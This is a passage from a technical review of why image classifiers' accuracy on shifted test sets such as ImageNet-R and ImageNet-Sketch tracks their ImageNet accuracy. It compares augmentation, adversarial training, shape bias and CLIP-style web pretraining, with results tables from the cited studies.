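The line can also slope downward, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse on shifted images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by combining misleading cues with wrong labels. In one experiment, they fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which geographic region was artificially linked to the label, then tested them on images without that link. The line sloped downward when about half of the training labels were wrong and the networks had memorized all the training labels.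 It sloped upward when the labels were correct or when training stopped before the networks had memorized everything, so the misleading cue alone was not enough to reverse it.

Their theorem shows how this happens in a linear classifier. To memorize wrong labels, the classifier puts small weights on many irrelevant measurements. If a shift moves these measurements in the direction opposite to the weights, and the classifier's correct answers had only small margins, the chance of an error approaches 1 as the number of irrelevant measurements grows. As with removed texture, the damage depends on how the shift lines up with the weights. More training data can make it worse, because a larger set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them. Memorized labels probably aren't a major factor for standard ImageNet models, since ImageNet has far fewer wrong labels than the satellite data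 in this experiment.

Other recent theory concerns cues that help on the training data but are unreliable elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shifted test set can reveal that a model relies on such cues. When the conditions hold, the strong positive relation between the two accuracies disappears. One such condition, described in a related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the cue's link to the label reverses or its signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise. Cue-conflict images come close to a reversal, and stylized photographs weaken the signal.

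According to this work, a test set with a strong positive line is a poor test of whether classifiers rely on unreliable cues. That seems right given the two-cue example, where texture supplies four fifths of the signal and removing it eliminates most of the accuracy above chance. The points still form a perfect rising line when both cues improve in proportion, so a rising line on sketches isn't evidence that classifiers ignore texture. The example also suggests that whether the line disappears depends on which classifiers we compare.

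An overall line can also hide groups of pictures on which better models do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that uses one set of models to find such groups in a shifted test set, then checked the results on other models. For PACS, they trained 2,804 models on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested them on 3,929 sketches. The correlation between accuracy on the training styles and accuracy on sketches was 0.81 for all the sketches, −0.33 for a selected group of 6–8% of them, and close to zero for a selected group of 60%.

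The search is designed to find negative correlations, so a small negative group isn't surprising. But the group isn't just hard pictures, because the pictures misclassified most often had a correlation near zero. In a set of chest X-rays, the negative group was much larger, with 77% of the pictures and a correlation of −0.60. The sketches in PACS seem to include few pictures on which better models do worse, perhaps because a sketch mostly removes misleading cues instead of reversing them, or because these models had already seen paintings and cartoons in training.

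Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a classification rule that depends on only a few features of the input generalizes after a shift if the training and test data overlap enough on both the features that determine the label and the features the rule uses. All other features can change freely. A rule based on outlines could therefore carry over from photographs to drawings with similar outlines, even if the surfaces look very different, but a rule based on fur has no such guarantee because the drawings contain little or no fur. A preference for rules with few features won't necessarily make a classifier use outlines, since a rule based on texture may need just as few.

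## Can a model trained only on ImageNet photographs rise above the line?

Several training methods lift a ResNet-50 above the baseline line, at least on renditions and sketches, without any new labeled photographs. The best lifts it by about ten percentage points on ImageNet-R, but the network still gets more than half of the renditions wrong. These methods all make fine surface detail a less reliable guide to the class during training. Most also raise shape bias, but it is much less clear that the higher shape bias causes the gains.

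### Training on stylized pictures

Geirhos and colleagues also used Stylized-ImageNet as a training set. Because the textures in it are random, a network can't use them to learn the classes. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22% with ordinary training, but its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 60.2% instead of 76.1%. Training on photographs and stylized pictures together brought accuracy back to 74.6%. A final round of training on photographs alone raised it to 76.7%, slightly above the ordinary network.

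Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested these networks on renditions and sketches in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, which compares 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways.

| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21% | 76.1% | 36.2% | 24.1% |
| Stylized | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Both | 33% | 74.6% | 41.6% | 29.7% |
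| Both, then photographs | 20% | 76.7% | 38.9% | 26.9% |

The stylized network is above the line, whatever the slope of the line. The ordinary ResNet-50 is close to the line, so any rising line predicts less than 24.1% on sketches for a network that scores only 60.2% on photographs. The stylized network scores 30.1%, so its effective robustness on sketches is at least six points. Its relative robustness is also six points.

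Joint training is the better choice because it gives about the same accuracy on sketches and slightly more on renditions, while losing little on photographs. The last row is odd because the network kept about half of its gains even though the final round of training on photographs returned its shape bias to the ordinary level.

Strictly speaking, these networks learned from more than photographs, because the stylized images take their textures from paintings. ImageNet-R also contains paintings, so some of the gain there may come from familiarity with brushstrokes, but that can't easily explain the gain on black-and-white sketches.

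### Penalizing local evidence

Wang and colleagues tried to discourage the use of texture without changing the training pictures. Their method, patch-wise adversarial regularization, is based on the idea that a small patch of an image shouldn't be enough to identify the object. It adds a second, very simple classifier to an early layer of the network. This side classifier is trained to predict the object at each position in that layer from the features at that position alone, which describe only a small patch of the picture.

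The two parts then train against each other. The side classifier learns to predict the label from single patches. The early layers learn to make it fail, while the complete network still has to classify the whole picture correctly. In symbols, with L for the error of the complete network and L_patch for the side classifier's error averaged over all positions, the main network minimizes

L − λ · L_patch

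The constant λ sets how strongly the method penalizes local evidence. If the method works as intended, a patch of fur is no longer enough to identify a dog, and the later layers have to combine information from several parts of the image.

Wang and colleagues took an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and trained it this way for five more passes through the photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 12.0% to 13.1%. This small gain was the net result of larger changes, as the new network recognized 1,617 sketches that the original got wrong but misclassified 1,098 that the original got right. It correctly identified the Afghan hound that AlexNet had labeled a mop, but labeled three keyboards, two of them drawn with missing keys, as crossword puzzles.

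A net gain of 519 sketches is too large to be due to chance in which sketches the test set includes. Some of it could come from the five extra passes, which the original AlexNet used for comparison did not have. If accuracy on photographs stayed the same, the effective robustness would be only about one point. Extra data augmentation raised the same method's score further, to 14.9%, so altering the pictures helped more than the penalty did.

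### Distorting the training photographs

Data augmentation randomly alters the training pictures while keeping their labels. Hendrycks and colleagues compared several kinds on ImageNet-R. The simplest, speckle noise, multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to 1. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting the picture or reducing its number of color levels.

DeepAugment, their own method, produces stranger pictures. It passes each photograph separately through two image-processing networks, one built for compression and one for increasing resolution. Normally the output looks much like the input, but DeepAugment first damages the networks, for example by setting some of their weights to zero, reversing the sign of others or scrambling the signal between layers. The result usually still shows a recognizable object, but with unnatural colors and surfaces. The classifier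 trains on the original photographs and both distorted versions.

The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50. The photographs are from the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R.

| Training | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

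Combining AugMix and DeepAugment yields nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that the two methods teach the network somewhat different things. The combination leaves error on photographs almost unchanged, so nearly all of its 10.7-point gain counts as effective robustness. Taori and colleagues placed this network 10.2 points above their line. They found 11.2 points for the larger ResNeXt-101, so the method doesn't merely make up for the weakness of a small model.

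The image networks in DeepAugment were trained on separate pictures, which could have given the classifier some outside information. Results from a variant called Noise2Net make it unlikely that this explains DeepAugment's performance. Noise2Net distorts each photograph with a small network whose weights are random and change with every batch, so the distorting network has learned nothing. A ResNet-50 trained with this version had an error rate of 57.6% on ImageNet-R, no worse than with standard DeepAugment. A classifier can therefore rise above the line using only ImageNet photographs and random distortions.

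The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of shift. Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, which contain ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognize types of business from photographs of North American storefronts and tested them on French ones. The error rate was 56.7% with ordinary training, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. Random distortions seem to help when the surfaces in the test pictures are unfamiliar, but not when the objects look different.

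### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also alters the training pictures, but not at random. For each photograph, an algorithm searches within a small limit for the change to the pixels that makes the network's error as large as possible, and the network then trains on the changed picture. With a limit of 4, for example, no pixel may change by more than 4 of the 255 steps between black and white. Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks trained this way are almost unable to classify pictures when everything but the finest detail is removed.

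Published results appear to conflict on whether adversarial training helps on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had an error rate of 68.6%, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary network. Taori and colleagues tested a network that combined adversarial training with feature denoising, which adds layers that smooth the network's internal signals. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points, the highest of any model trained without extra data, and it was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

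The difference between these last two numbers comes from how they are defined. With f for the ordinary network and f′ for the adversarially trained one, subtracting relative robustness from effective robustness gives

ρ(f′) − τ(f′) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f′))

The right-hand side is the ordinary network's accuracy on renditions minus the accuracy the line predicts for the new network. If the ordinary network is on the line, this difference is how far the prediction fell because the new network is worse at photographs. Here it is 17.0 points, so only 5.7 of the 22.7 points come from the new network recognizing more renditions.

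The network tested by Hendrycks and colleagues also seems to be well above the line. Its error on photographs is 25.1%, about three times the ordinary network's, so a line with a slope of 0.76 predicts a score of only about 17% on renditions. The network actually scores 31.4%, which makes its effective robustness about 14 points, or 9 to 18 points for slopes between 0.5 and 1. The gap between its scores on the two test sets is also narrower than the ordinary network's, at 43.5 points instead of 56.0. But its relative robustness is −4.7 points, which means it classifies renditions less accurately than the ordinary network.

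The two networks therefore give the same result for effective robustness, but adversarial training helped only one of them. This difference is partly due to how strongly and how well each was trained. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a series of ResNet-50s that differ only in the limit on adversarial changes to the training images.

| Limit on changes | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
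|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 21% | 75.8% | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 73.7% | 39.4% | 24.7% |
| 1 | 45% | 72.0% | 41.0% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 54% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 62% | 63.9% | 38.9% | 21.9% |
| 8 | 72% | 54.5% | 34.8% | 18.6% |

Adversarial training improves accuracy on renditions when the perturbation limit is small but lowers it when the limit is large. On sketches, the gain is at most about one point and disappears by a limit of 2. Assuming a slope of 0.76, effective robustness on ImageNet-R would be about 9 points at a limit of 1 and about 14 points at a limit of 8, even though the second network recognizes fewer renditions.

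The network that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had a limit of 4, but it was trained with a method that needs less compute and scored 53.8% on ImageNet, compared with 63.9% for the network with the same limit in the table. Networks with the same architecture and limit can therefore lose about five points on renditions or gain about three.

Resistance to adversarial changes is also a poor predictor of success on renditions in general. Across the models that Taori and colleagues tested, its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.30, and the correlation for resistance to artificial corruptions, such as blur and noise, was 0.35. Each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Among models with some robustness technique other than adversarial training, including those trained with augmentation, the correlation for corruptions rose to 0.76. A network in this group that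 copes well with blur and noise will probably also do relatively well on renditions.

### How far to trust the differences

Most of the figures so far come from a single trained network per method, although chance affects how each network turns out. *BiasBed* measured this effect by training a ResNet-50 about ten times with each of several methods. The effect was large on the small set of edge drawings. Ordinary training averaged 22.6% when the researchers chose the final version of each network by its accuracy on photographs, and 32.6% when they chose it by its accuracy on the drawings. A paper that made the second choice only for its own method could report a ten-point gain even if the method had no effect.

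ImageNet-R is much larger, and repeated runs on it differ less. The ordinary networks averaged 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. These scores are far lower than in the other studies, so only the differences within *BiasBed* are useful. Networks trained on stylized pictures averaged 25.0%. The two versions of DeepAugment, each using one image network, averaged 26.5% and 27.8%. Three methods that alter the network's internal signals instead of its training pictures didn't help, averaging 21.4–22.7%.

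The statistical test in *BiasBed*, however, found no method significantly better than ordinary training on test sets with a true shift. At most seven sets met this condition, and the test uses only the methods' ranks on each set, ignoring the size of a difference and how consistently it appears across runs. With so few sets, it would miss many real effects, and the researchers warn against reading the result as proof that the methods are equal. The result is good reason to doubt that any of these methods helps on shifted pictures in general, but it does little to weaken the evidence for gains on ImageNet-R, where the best methods are ahead by about four or five points.

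### Does shape bias cause the gains?

Geirhos and colleagues argued that a network that relies on shape should cope better when texture changes. Their stylized network fits this, but we can't use one network to separate the effect of shape bias from everything else the training changed. The 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared are better evidence because they share an architecture. The table shows six that cover a wide range of shape biases. The last column gives rough estimates of effective robustness, based on a line that passes through the ordinary ResNet-50 and has the five-set slope of 0.76.

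| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Estimated effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe (torchvision) | 17% | 80.3% | 41.6% | 1 point |
| NoisyMix, a form of augmentation | 32% | 77.1% | 45.8% | 9 points |
| Noisy pictures | 51% | 67.2% | 36.6% | 8 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 46.8% | 11 points |
| Adversarial, limit of 8 | 72% | 54.5% | 34.8% | 14 points |
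| Stylized pictures | 81% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 16 points |

Shape bias is a poor predictor of how many renditions these networks recognize. The two networks with shape biases of 51% and 52% differ by ten points in accuracy on renditions, and the network with the lowest shape bias recognizes more renditions than the one with the highest. Effective robustness, however, rises fairly steadily with shape bias. This is partly because, across the 48 networks, those with higher shape bias tend to have lower ImageNet accuracy, which lowers the score that the line predicts. Effective robustness alone therefore makes shape bias look much more important for recognizing drawings than it is.

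Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that shape bias can't explain generalization by itself. Among networks without adversarial training, they did find a moderate correlation between shape bias and average accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylized pictures. That average can mislead, because two of the networks had trained on stylized pictures and scored about 91% on them, compared with 37% for the ordinary network.

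Three other networks in the same study allow a more controlled comparison. They were trained on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and they differ in which of the two determined the label.

| Label comes from | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 20% | 75.3% | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| Shape | 28% | 76.2% | 40.6% | 27.9% |
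| A mixture of both | 26% | 76.9% | 40.8% | 28.4% |

Training on strange-looking pictures is evidently not enough, since the network that learned to name the texture did hardly any better than an ordinary one. Rewarding the use of shape added about four points on both test sets, which is the best evidence here that learning about shape helps. But the network trained on mixed labels did just as well with a slightly lower shape bias, so the ability to use shape seems to matter, rather than a preference for shape when the cues disagree.

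We also can't tell from the cue-conflict score what kind of shape a network has learned. In *BiasBed*, training on stylized pictures raised accuracy on edge drawings from 22.6% to 58.4%, but left accuracy on silhouettes at about 47%. If the networks had simply become better at recognizing outlines, they should have improved on both. They may instead have learned to find contours in pictures full of distracting detail, which wouldn't help much with a solid black shape. In the hidden-shape test by Lu and colleagues, too, a high shape bias didn't guarantee that a network could find large-scale shapes.

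None of this means that dependence on texture is harmless. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for it without using conflicting cues. Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns of different widths and directions, called its spatial frequencies. Broad waves describe large areas of light and dark, and narrow ones describe fine detail. For each ImageNet class, the researchers searched for a small group of frequencies that a network could use to recognize that class:

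1. They divided the full range of frequencies into large blocks and drew many random selections, each containing 60% of the blocks.
2. They removed all other frequencies from the pictures and measured the network's error on the class.
3. They kept the selections with the lowest error, divided them into smaller blocks and repeated the process.

After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained. A class counted as having a frequency shortcut if the network still recognized most of its pictures from these frequencies alone. Both CNNs and transformers had learned such shortcuts, most of which corresponded to textures. The shortcuts were associated with good results on shifted test sets that keep most of the original texture, and with poor results on renditions.

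This supports the idea that texture is part of the problem, and explains why the problem can go unnoticed on test sets made of photographs. But the comparison is between classes, and classes with a distinctive texture may be harder to recognize in a drawing for other reasons. For example, a drawing of a leopard without its spots lacks information that training on shape can't restore.

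## How much does diverse pretraining help, and which part of it matters?

Pretraining on large collections of web images can raise accuracy on renditions and sketches far more than any method that uses only ImageNet. The best version of the original CLIP scores 51 points higher on ImageNet-R than an ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Most of this gain seems to come from the choice of training images, and much less from captions, prompts or the training objective. However, most of the gain disappears if the baseline also accounts for each model's accuracy on images from its own training source.

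### Extra training data before CLIP

Taori and colleagues tested 30 models trained on much more data than ImageNet's standard 1.28 million photographs. The best of them had an effective robustness of 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, compared with 11.2 for the best network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The models far above the line on both renditions and sketches were several ResNets and ResNeXts trained on a billion Instagram images and one EfficientNet trained on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of 300 million images.

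The benefit was much smaller on new photographs. On ImageNetV2, several of the Instagram models were about 1.5 points above the line, and the EfficientNet was 1.1 points above it.

More images or classes didn't always help with renditions either. Several ResNets trained on YFCC-100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr images, or on the full ImageNet database of roughly 21,000 classes had effective robustness near or below zero on both sets. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on 125, 250 or 500 of the standard ImageNet classes and tested them all on the same 125. The number of classes changed the networks' accuracy but not their effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

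Instagram users post drawings and paintings as well as photographs, so these models may have seen many renditions in training. Taori and colleagues asked the dataset's creators how common renditions were, but had no estimate by the time they published.

### CLIP compared with an equally accurate network

CLIP's developers compared its best version with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. Both models classify 76.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly.

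| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |

If the ResNet-101 is close to the baseline, the last column is a rough estimate of CLIP's effective robustness. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes to choose from. The large gain on ObjectNet, which consists of photographs, suggests that CLIP's advantage isn't limited to renditions.

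Diverse pretraining doesn't help on every kind of test. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on all seven sets of naturally collected images, but generally did no better than the corresponding standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from a ResNet-101 in many ways that could explain its results. CLIP's developers had already found that the network's type and size don't affect its robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues examined five other possible causes in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

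| Possible cause | Evidence | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | networks trained on random parts of ImageNet | unchanged |
| Captions during training | the same photographs with captions or with labels | about the same |
| Prompts at test time | one CLIP model with many different prompts | no real gain |
| Contrastive loss | contrastive methods trained on ImageNet without captions | little or none |
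| Choice of training images | models trained on YFCC instead of ImageNet | higher |

The contrastive loss is the quantity that CLIP's training minimizes. For each image in a batch, CLIP has to pick out the right caption from all the captions in the batch. If s_j is the similarity between the image and caption j, s_own is its similarity to its own caption, and τ is a constant that the model also learns, the loss for that image is

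−log( exp(s_own/τ) / Σ exp(s_j/τ) )

The sum runs over every caption in the batch. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. CLIP also computes a loss for matching each caption to the right image, and averages the two losses.

Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions to separate the effect of captions from the effect of the images. It pairs 463,622 labeled ImageNet training photographs with their original Flickr text, which consists of a title, a description and tags. For 94% of the photographs, this text includes the name of the class.

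They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs and captions, and the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the photographs and labels. On most of the shifted test sets, both models followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The CLIP model trained on the fullest captions recognized 31.5% of ImageNet photographs, 10.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R and 2.7% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. The ordinary classifier reached 48.7% on ImageNet, so the captions made the task harder. When Fang and colleagues replaced each caption with a template containing only the class name, the CLIP model reached 50.5%, again without any gain in effective robustness.

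Half a million captions might be too few to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new image encoder and the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. Accuracy rose, but the models stayed on the line.

The choice of prompts didn't explain CLIP's robustness either. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests with different templates, synonyms for the class names and random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as happens when random guesses are mixed into a model's predictions.

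The best evidence that the images matter comes from YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million Flickr images with English text. CLIP models trained on this set are above the ImageNet line. To test whether the captions explain this, Fang and colleagues used SimCLR to train an image encoder on the images alone. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for 1.7 million images, and trained the encoder further on those labels. This procedure uses no language model and discards most of the text.

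| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

If the average covers the same five sets as the line with a slope of 0.76, that line predicts 13.4% for the CLIP model and 12.6% for the other. Their effective robustness is then nearly the same, at 6.5 and 6.2 points. Captions are useful in this setting mainly because they let researchers collect a varied training set without paying anyone to label it.

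The case against the other causes is a little weaker than the table suggests. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images based on earlier experiments with networks trained on parts of ImageNet, but CLIP's training set is more than 300 times as large as all of ImageNet. Their tests of contrastive methods used only ImageNet. The YFCC experiment doesn't show what would happen without a contrastive loss, because SimCLR is itself a contrastive method. They did train an ordinary classifier from scratch on the 1.7 million labeled images, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison. The Instagram models strengthen the case, because they reached high effective robustness on renditions before CLIP's method of matching images with captions was in wide use.

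### Could more detailed captions help?

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, argue that the captions and the contrastive loss do matter. In the example of cows on grass, the cows vary a lot in appearance while the grass mostly looks the same, so an ordinary classifier learns the grass more easily. But a batch for contrastive training may contain several pictures of cows on grass, each with its own caption. To match "a brown cow lying down" with the right picture, the model has to learn what the cow looks like, because the grass doesn't distinguish one picture from another.

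Xue and colleagues made this precise with a simple model. Each picture has one measurement of the object and one of the background. For the two classes, the object measurement averages 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of σ. The background measurement also averages 1 or −1 but varies very little, and its sign matches the class in a share p of the training pictures. After contrastive training with linear encoders, the model classifies a picture by the sign of approximately

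(1 + σ²) · object + (2p − 1) · background

If σ is 1 and p is close to 1, the weights are 2 for the object and 1 for the background. When the background belongs to the wrong class, the total for a picture of the first class averages 2 − 1 = 1, with a standard deviation of 2, so the model is right 69% of the time. On a test set where half the backgrounds are wrong, the model's accuracy is 81%, and no model could exceed 85%. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary classifier gets at most 67% on this test set and at most 33% on the pictures with wrong backgrounds.

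The extra weight on the object comes from captions that describe how individual objects differ. If every caption said only "cow" or "grass", both weights would be about 1, and the model would do no better than chance when the background was wrong. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

Captions can also teach a model about one class from pictures of another. If every picture labeled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier may treat the leaves as part of what makes something a tree. A picture of a wolf in front of a bare tree could correct this, but the label "wolf" alone gives a classifier no training signal about the tree. A model trained on captions can learn from the picture if the caption mentions the tree.

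Xue and colleagues' experiments on real pictures only partly support the theory. They trained small networks on top of fixed, pretrained encoders, using two collections of captioned images, and tested them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Contrastive training gave higher effective robustness than training on labels, but lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the two methods recognized about the same share of the shifted pictures. Replacing the captions with class labels reduced robustness. Removing the comparisons between pictures of the same class also reduced it, in a separate experiment with encoders trained from scratch.

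These results don't necessarily contradict the ImageNet-Captions experiment. People write Flickr captions for their friends, and many describe the object poorly. One photograph of a rocking chair has the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a description that doesn't mention what the chair looks like. Captions like this may add little to a label even if detailed ones would add a lot. ImageNet also contains very few renditions, so a model trained on it can't learn much about how cartoons or sketches depict an object, however good the captions are. A better test would compare detailed captions with class labels on the same large set of web images. For now, there is much stronger evidence that the choice of images matters. Changing the images moves models well above the line, while the benefit of captions has appeared mainly in simplified models and small experiments.

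### Mixing several web sources

If variety is what matters, combining several sources should help. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on six sources: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (general web pages), RedCaps (Reddit), Shutterstock and WIT (Wikipedia). Most sources had 12 to 15 million images, and WIT had 5 million.

No source was best on every test. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, and those trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and test accuracy was the same for all six sources. Wikipedia images, which people select carefully, did not consistently produce more robust models than sources with little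 filtering.

Nguyen and colleagues then mixed YFCC and LAION in equal parts, keeping the total at 15 million images. The mixture's line lay between those of the two sources, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images gave almost the same line as the 15-million mixture, which is further evidence that the number of images doesn't determine effective robustness.

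Combining separately trained models had a similar effect. When Nguyen and colleagues added the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weights, the combined model fell on the same line as a single model trained on an equal mixture of the two datasets. This gives dataset designers a way to predict the effect of a mixture without training a new model on it.

Adding a source can lower effective robustness on renditions if the new images help less with renditions than the old ones do. It can still raise the number of renditions a model recognizes, because more data usually improves accuracy on ordinary photographs, and accuracy on renditions tends to rise with it. "Diverse" is too vague a description of what helps. ImageNet and YFCC both draw heavily on Flickr photographs, which may be why switching from one to the other brings a much smaller gain on renditions than switching to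 LAION.

### Is ImageNet the right baseline?

When ImageNet is the only reference, a CLIP model trained on LAION looks more robust because ImageNet accuracy understates how well the model does on images like those it was trained on. The same happened with the YFCC models on ImageNetV2.

Shi and colleagues corrected for this by using two reference test sets, one for each training source. To make a reference set for LAION, they searched its captions for ImageNet class names, used the matches as labels and held out a balanced sample of the images. If x is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on the LAION set, the predicted accuracy β on the shifted set follows from

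logit(β) = w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b

Shi and colleagues fitted a plane, instead of a line, to models trained on ImageNet, on LAION and on mixtures of the two. Compared with a fit using ImageNet alone, this raised R² from 0.22 to 0.98 for ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 for ImageNet-Sketch.

The next table gives average effective robustness in percentage points, first with ImageNet as the only reference and then with both references. The single-reference line is fitted to LAION models as well, so standard ImageNet models fall below it, and the figures aren't comparable with those of Taori and colleagues.

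| Models | ImageNet-R, one reference | ImageNet-R, two | Sketch, one reference | Sketch, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | −9.5 | −0.5 | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Trained on LAION | 9.5 | −0.7 | 8.7 | −1.1 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 39.8 | 7.5 | 38.9 | −1.3 |

With one reference, the LAION models are 19 points above the ImageNet models on renditions and 16 points above them on sketches. With two references, both differences almost disappear. This is partly expected because LAION accuracy helps to identify which models trained on LAION, so a plane fitted with it can account for any difference between the groups. The OpenCLIP models are a better test because Shi and colleagues left them out of the fit. With two references, their advantage on sketches disappears, and about a fifth of their advantage on renditions remains.

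Models trained on YFCC had small gains to begin with, and their average effective robustness on ImageNet-R fell from 3.4 to 1.1 points.

Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP-style models generally have no real advantage in effective robustness. This conclusion depends on what the second reference set, LAION, contains. Its images come from ordinary web pages, so the held-out ones probably include some drawings and cartoons. A model that has learned to recognize drawings will then score higher on this set, and the plane will predict a higher score on ImageNet-R. Controlling for LAION accuracy would therefore remove part of the ability we want to measure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that test sets such as ImageNet-R may not be truly unfamiliar to models trained on web data.

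Of two models with the same ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on LAION should recognize many more sketches. But its accuracy on LAION images predicts most of its success on sketches, so that success doesn't show that CLIP's training method carries over to unfamiliar images better than ordinary training does. No one outside OpenAI can run this test on OpenAI's own CLIP, because OpenAI hasn't released the training data.

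### What fine-tuning on ImageNet does

Training CLIP further on ImageNet's labeled photographs improves its accuracy on ImageNet but usually reduces its robustness. *CLIP*, OpenAI's post announcing the model, compares a network trained on ImageNet to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. OpenAI tested this idea by keeping CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitting a new linear classifier to ImageNet's training photographs.

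| Test set | CLIP using class names | CLIP with a classifier fitted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.2% | 57.4% |

The new classifier was much better on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but worse on renditions and sketches. Learning which objects each ImageNet class name covers can't fully explain the improvement on photographs, because that knowledge should also have helped on ImageNet-Sketch, which has the same 1,000 classes.

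Averaged over seven shifted sets, CLIP's advantage over standard models almost disappeared, but a good part of it seems to have survived on renditions and sketches. If we draw a line with a slope of 0.76 through the ResNet-101's results, CLIP's effective robustness falls after fitting the new classifier from 51 to about 35 points on ImageNet-R and from 35 to about 23 points on ImageNet-Sketch. Slopes between 0.5 and 1 give 32–39 and 19–26 points after fitting. The estimate for sketches is more reliable because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the classes, and the new classifier may have improved by a different amount on those.

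A classifier fitted to CLIP's features with only 16 labeled photographs per class matches the original CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but is less robust on the shifted test sets. Robustness can therefore fall even when ImageNet accuracy doesn't rise.

Fine-tuning usually changes the image encoder too. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning continues. *Interpreting CLIP* compared 16 CLIP encoders before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Their average effective robustness over five shifted test sets fell, but it stayed well above zero for almost all the pretraining collections.

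The loss of robustness also seems to be visible inside the encoders. In many of the robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers that describe an image were far larger than the rest. These outliers disappeared after fine-tuning, and *Interpreting CLIP* found none in models trained only on ImageNet, with or without captions. They may be a useful warning sign when the training data is secret, but some robust models lack them, and their presence doesn't show that they cause the robustness.

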